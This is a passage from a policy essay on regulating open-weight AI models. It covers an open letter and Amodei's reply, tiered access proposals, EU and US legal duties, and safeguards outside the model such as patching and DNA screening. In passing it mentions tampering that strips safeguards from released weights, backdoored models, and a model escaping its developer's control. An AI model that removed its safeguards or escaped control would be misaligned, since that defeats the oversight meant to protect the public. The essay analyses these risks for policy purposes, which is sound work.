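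The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They think competition will lower prices, and that customers will keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They accept that a developer cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

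The signatories have good evidence on defence, since hosted filters obstructed Hugging Face's investigation. They also have a point about outside research. The groups that exposed the weaknesses of TAR and RepNoise could do so because they had the weights, and EleutherAI, which helped to produce the most durable filtering results so far, is itself a signatory. But a developer cannot recall a released model when outsiders find a weakness in it, so waiting for demonstrated harm is also riskier.

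Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, opposed the letter less than the surrounding argument suggested. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese models, arguing that legitimate American businesses are not the people most likely to misuse a model. Instead, he called for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

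His main disagreement with the signatories was over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. That is plausible for biology, although he presents it as a worry, not a measured result. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, because the same model can help both attackers and defenders find flaws, and a software company can sometimes publish a fix within days.

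A rule that treats open and closed models alike would probably still be harder for open ones to meet, because a fair test of an open-weight model has to include tampering, and its developer cannot promise to correct problems after release. This difference follows from how the models are distributed, so it is not evidence of bias. But it gives the choice of tests and pass marks large commercial consequences.

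Companies on both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of rules that entrench the largest companies. Nvidia sells the processors that people need to run open models, and many other signatories sell services built on them. Some supporters have concerns beyond business. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. A better tampering test would not answer that concern, because even if a closed model were perfectly safe, its owner would still decide who can use it.

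### Openness in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise between a ban and unrestricted release. Most models would stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They compare this with dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive genetic and medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated environment on someone else's computers where they could experiment with the model without receiving the weights.

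For a really dangerous model, a sandbox is more dependable than letting verified researchers download a copy, because the sandbox's operator keeps the controls a host has, while a researcher can leak the copy. Neither arrangement would help a hospital or small company that needed to run a powerful model on its own machines. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

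Under the proposal, government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology, because formal international standards take too long. Shared thresholds would directly address the problem of the weakest available model, but only if developers in China, the United States and Europe all used them. Amodei makes the same point about mandatory testing, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

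### Legal duties by late 2026

Developers of the largest open-weight models have legal duties in the European Union. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 50 billion active parameters would pass that mark after training on about 33 trillion tokens. The developer of a systemic-risk model has to test it, including with adversarial methods, and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open weights are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users.

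AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as US states with laws on frontier models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework as easily as any other developer, but may never hear of an incident on a user's own machine.

Federal rules were still voluntary in November. President Trump's executive order of 2 June directed agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. Several proposals would go further:

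- The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk reports that the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.
- A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes.
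- Anthropic's own draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if a disaster was foreseeable in the near future. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that this means damage above $1 billion, or death or serious injury for over 50 people, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

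For open weights, the timing of these powers matters more than their strength. A judge can order a host to switch off a model after a problem appears, but neither a court order nor a kill switch will delete private copies. The American AI Security Act rightly puts the review before release, though a missed deadline would have permanent consequences for an open-weight model. The review would also need to include tampering tests.

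Another of Gottheimer's bills, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. That might protect agencies from backdoored ones, but it would not affect criminals who download these models. It could also prevent an agency from investigating an attack as Hugging Face did.

It is unclear which proposal, if any, will pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of new laws uncertain, even though frontier-model rules have support in both parties. Lau, Frame and colleagues thought the states might move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 1 December 2026).

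### Protections outside the model

An attacker usually needs more than a model's answer. A hacker needs a computer with an unpatched flaw, and someone building a biological weapon needs materials and a laboratory. Protections on those computers, materials and laboratories work regardless of which model the attacker used or how much the attacker altered it.

| Harm | Protection outside the model | Main gap |
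|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Find and repair flaws faster | Old equipment and slow updates |
| Viruses and toxins made from ordered DNA | Screen orders and customers | Suppliers that do not screen, and natural samples |
| Chemical weapons | Control sales of key ingredients | Ingredients with common legitimate uses |
| Fraud | Check unusual payments and identities | Victims who approve the payment themselves |
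| Sexual images of children or of real people without consent | Remove images and prosecute offenders | The harm begins when the model makes the image |

Repairing a software flaw involves finding it, writing a fix, testing it and getting it onto users' machines. Models can speed up the first two steps, but the last often takes longest, and a public fix can show attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from fixes that users had not yet received. Software companies can shorten that delay by publishing a fix and the update containing it at nearly the same time, and by installing updates automatically. A water company with 20-year-old control equipment may instead have to disconnect the equipment from the internet. Gottheimer wants more staff and money for CISA, the federal agency that helps such organisations defend themselves, and MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators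 have also sought more funding for it.

DNA screening covers a different route to harm. Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it chemically. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins before filling the order. Their staff examine any close match and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. A person with a fully altered model and perfect instructions would still have to get past this check. Özcan and colleagues recommend more rigorous screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to obtain.

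Screening DNA orders can fail if a customer splits an order among several companies, makes the DNA with a laboratory machine, or finds a supplier that doesn't screen. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's developers then improved it. Unlike the publisher of open weights, a screening company can update its software for the next order. Screening cannot stop someone who grows a dangerous organism from a natural sample, and it doesn't apply to chemical attacks.

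These protections help least against image abuse, because an offender with a working model needs no further materials. Keeping the harmful ability out of the released weights therefore matters more for image abuse than for a cyberattack that a software update could stop.
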